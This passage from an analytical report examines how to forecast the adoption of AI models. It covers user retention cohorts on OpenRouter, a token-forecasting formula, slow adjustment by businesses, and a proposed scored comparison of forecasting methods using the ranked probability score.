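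To measure retention, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users into cohorts by the month they started using a model, then recorded how many were active in later months. Retention was highest among people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40 percent of them were still using those models in the fifth month. Most other cohorts shrank much faster. Tunguz puts retention for AI models between the high single digits and about 40 percent, compared with about 80 percent for Facebook and Instagram.

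Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the lasting cohorts to a "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that a model keeps its early customers if it is the first that can do a particular job, because those customers build their systems around it. GPT-4o mini fits this pattern, since people who started using it at launch in July 2024 stayed while later users left. The researchers found no lasting cohort for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They suggest that spotting these cohorts early may be the best way to predict a model's lasting success, but they identified the cohorts only after they had lasted and did not test the idea on new models. With so many models and starting months, some cohorts would also do unusually well by chance.

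A model can be heavily used even if it retains few users. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept few users in any cohort, yet in Fradkin's data from early 2025 it generated more tokens per day on average than any other model. New customers can replace those who leave, and a few large customers who stay can account for more use than thousands of small ones who leave. Some customers also come back. Aubakirova and colleagues found that retention for some DeepSeek cohorts rose again after two or three months, and suggest that these users had tried alternatives and returned.

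Vercel observed an extreme case of replacement when Claude Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after a three-week suspension under export controls. Its daily tokens returned almost exactly to their earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. A forecast of tokens therefore needs three quantities,

next month's tokens = r × g × T + N,

where T is this month's tokens, r is the fraction of them that came from customers who stay, g is the change in those customers' use, and N is the tokens from new or returning customers. If a model has 10 trillion tokens, customers responsible for 40 percent of them stay and increase their use by half, and others bring 5 trillion, it will have 11 trillion the next month. Its use will have grown by a tenth even though it lost most of its old traffic. Published retention rates count users and not tokens, so they can't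 be used for r directly.

### Organisations that change slowly

Adoption may be slow partly for reasons unrelated to the models' quality or price. A hospital that wants to use a new model may need a security review, a contract, new tests of its software and training for its staff. A higher benchmark score doesn't make these steps faster. If they determine how quickly adoption happens, both methods can be wrong about the timing even when they are right about the direction.

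A simple way to include this is to assume that a group's share moves only part of the way towards its eventual level in each period:

next share = current share + λ × (target share − current share).

The target is the share the choice model predicts, and λ is the fraction of the gap to that target that customers close in one period. This is the benchmark method when λ is 1, and the predicted share stays the same when λ is 0.

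Suppose the target share for open-weight models is 90 percent everywhere. Their share on OpenRouter rose from 31 to 78 percent in a year, closing about 80 percent of the gap. Menlo Ventures estimates that their share among businesses rose from 11 to 19 percent, closing about 10 percent of the gap. Under this assumption, the businesses in Menlo's data are moving toward the same share as OpenRouter's customers, but much more slowly.

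But those businesses may also have a different target. If they place more value on customer support, legal certainty and an established supplier, 19 percent may be close to all the open-weight use they want. Both explanations fit one year's figures, but next year's figures can separate them. The share would rise to about 26 percent by September 2027 if the businesses are slowly adjusting towards 90 percent, but would barely change if their target is near 19 percent.

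Vercel's customers seem to switch models quickly. Among thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Changing models on Vercel's gateway requires editing one line of code, so the slow steps are more likely to come before a company starts using a gateway, or when it has to leave a supplier with which it has a direct contract. Even on Vercel, adjustment was not immediate. Customers were still moving to cheaper models in July, when price changes had almost no effect on the average price per token. That average fell by 13.6 percent, but would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models.

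### Forecasts by people in the industry

Experts who follow the market closely have also made some forecasts. Vercel wrote in its July report that an open-weight developer would soon have the second-most tokens on its gateway, and DeepSeek reached second place that month. This prediction was fairly safe, since DeepSeek already had 22.6 percent of tokens in June, up from below 1 percent in April, and was less than two points behind Google. Lambert and Brand thought early downloads of Qwen3.5 indicated that Qwen would continue to dominate open-weight models.

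Neither forecast included both a date and a probability, so it's hard to say how much credit the forecasters deserve. A panel of experts could supply both. The panel would have to answer questions about particular groups of models, because a forecast of how many people will use AI in 2030 doesn't help an agency decide which models to test.

### A scored comparison

No published study seems to score the benchmark and usage methods against each other on the same questions. Researchers could do this with existing data, by forecasting the open-weight share of tokens and of spending on OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel, and the Chinese share of new downloads among the models that Lambert and Brand track. Forecasters would submit their first answers by January 4, 2027, for the weeks beginning April 5, 2027, July 5, 2027, and January 3, 2028, using monthly figures where weekly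 ones don't exist, and would submit new forecasts every quarter. The organisers would have to fix the definition of each group in advance, since Vercel's figures for July and August may already be based on different definitions.

The comparison would include five forecasts: one that assumes no change, one that extends recent trends, one from a choice model, one that combines the trend and choice-model forecasts through slow adjustment, and one from an expert panel. The choice model should use only weights estimated from earlier data. It should run twice, first with forecast scores and prices and later with the actual ones. If the second run were much more accurate, the method's main weakness would be predicting what companies release, and its account of how customers choose could still be sound.

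Forecasters should give probabilities for several ranges, because a single number doesn't show how confident they are. The ranked probability score is a suitable way to grade these forecasts. For each boundary between ranges, it takes the forecast probability that the result will fall below the boundary, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of the squares, and lower is better.

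Suppose the ranges for OpenRouter's open-weight share are below 70 percent, 70 to 80, 80 to 90, and above 90, and the actual share turns out to be 84 percent. A forecaster who gave these ranges probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent would score

0.1² + 0.5² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.27.

The no-change forecast also needs a spread of probabilities, which the organisers could base on how much shares moved over earlier periods of the same length. If it gave probabilities of 10, 60, 20 and 10 percent, it would score 0.51. The forecaster's score would be 47 percent lower, and the study could report this reduction for each method, target and period.

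A year of quarterly forecasts would produce only four results per target for the three-month period, and the targets would not be independent, because a single popular release could affect all of them. Researchers could get more results sooner by applying the methods to 2025 and 2026 with only the information available at the time. But anyone who designs a method now already knows that open-weight models took most of OpenRouter's tokens and may unintentionally build that knowledge into the method, so the live forecasts should count for more.
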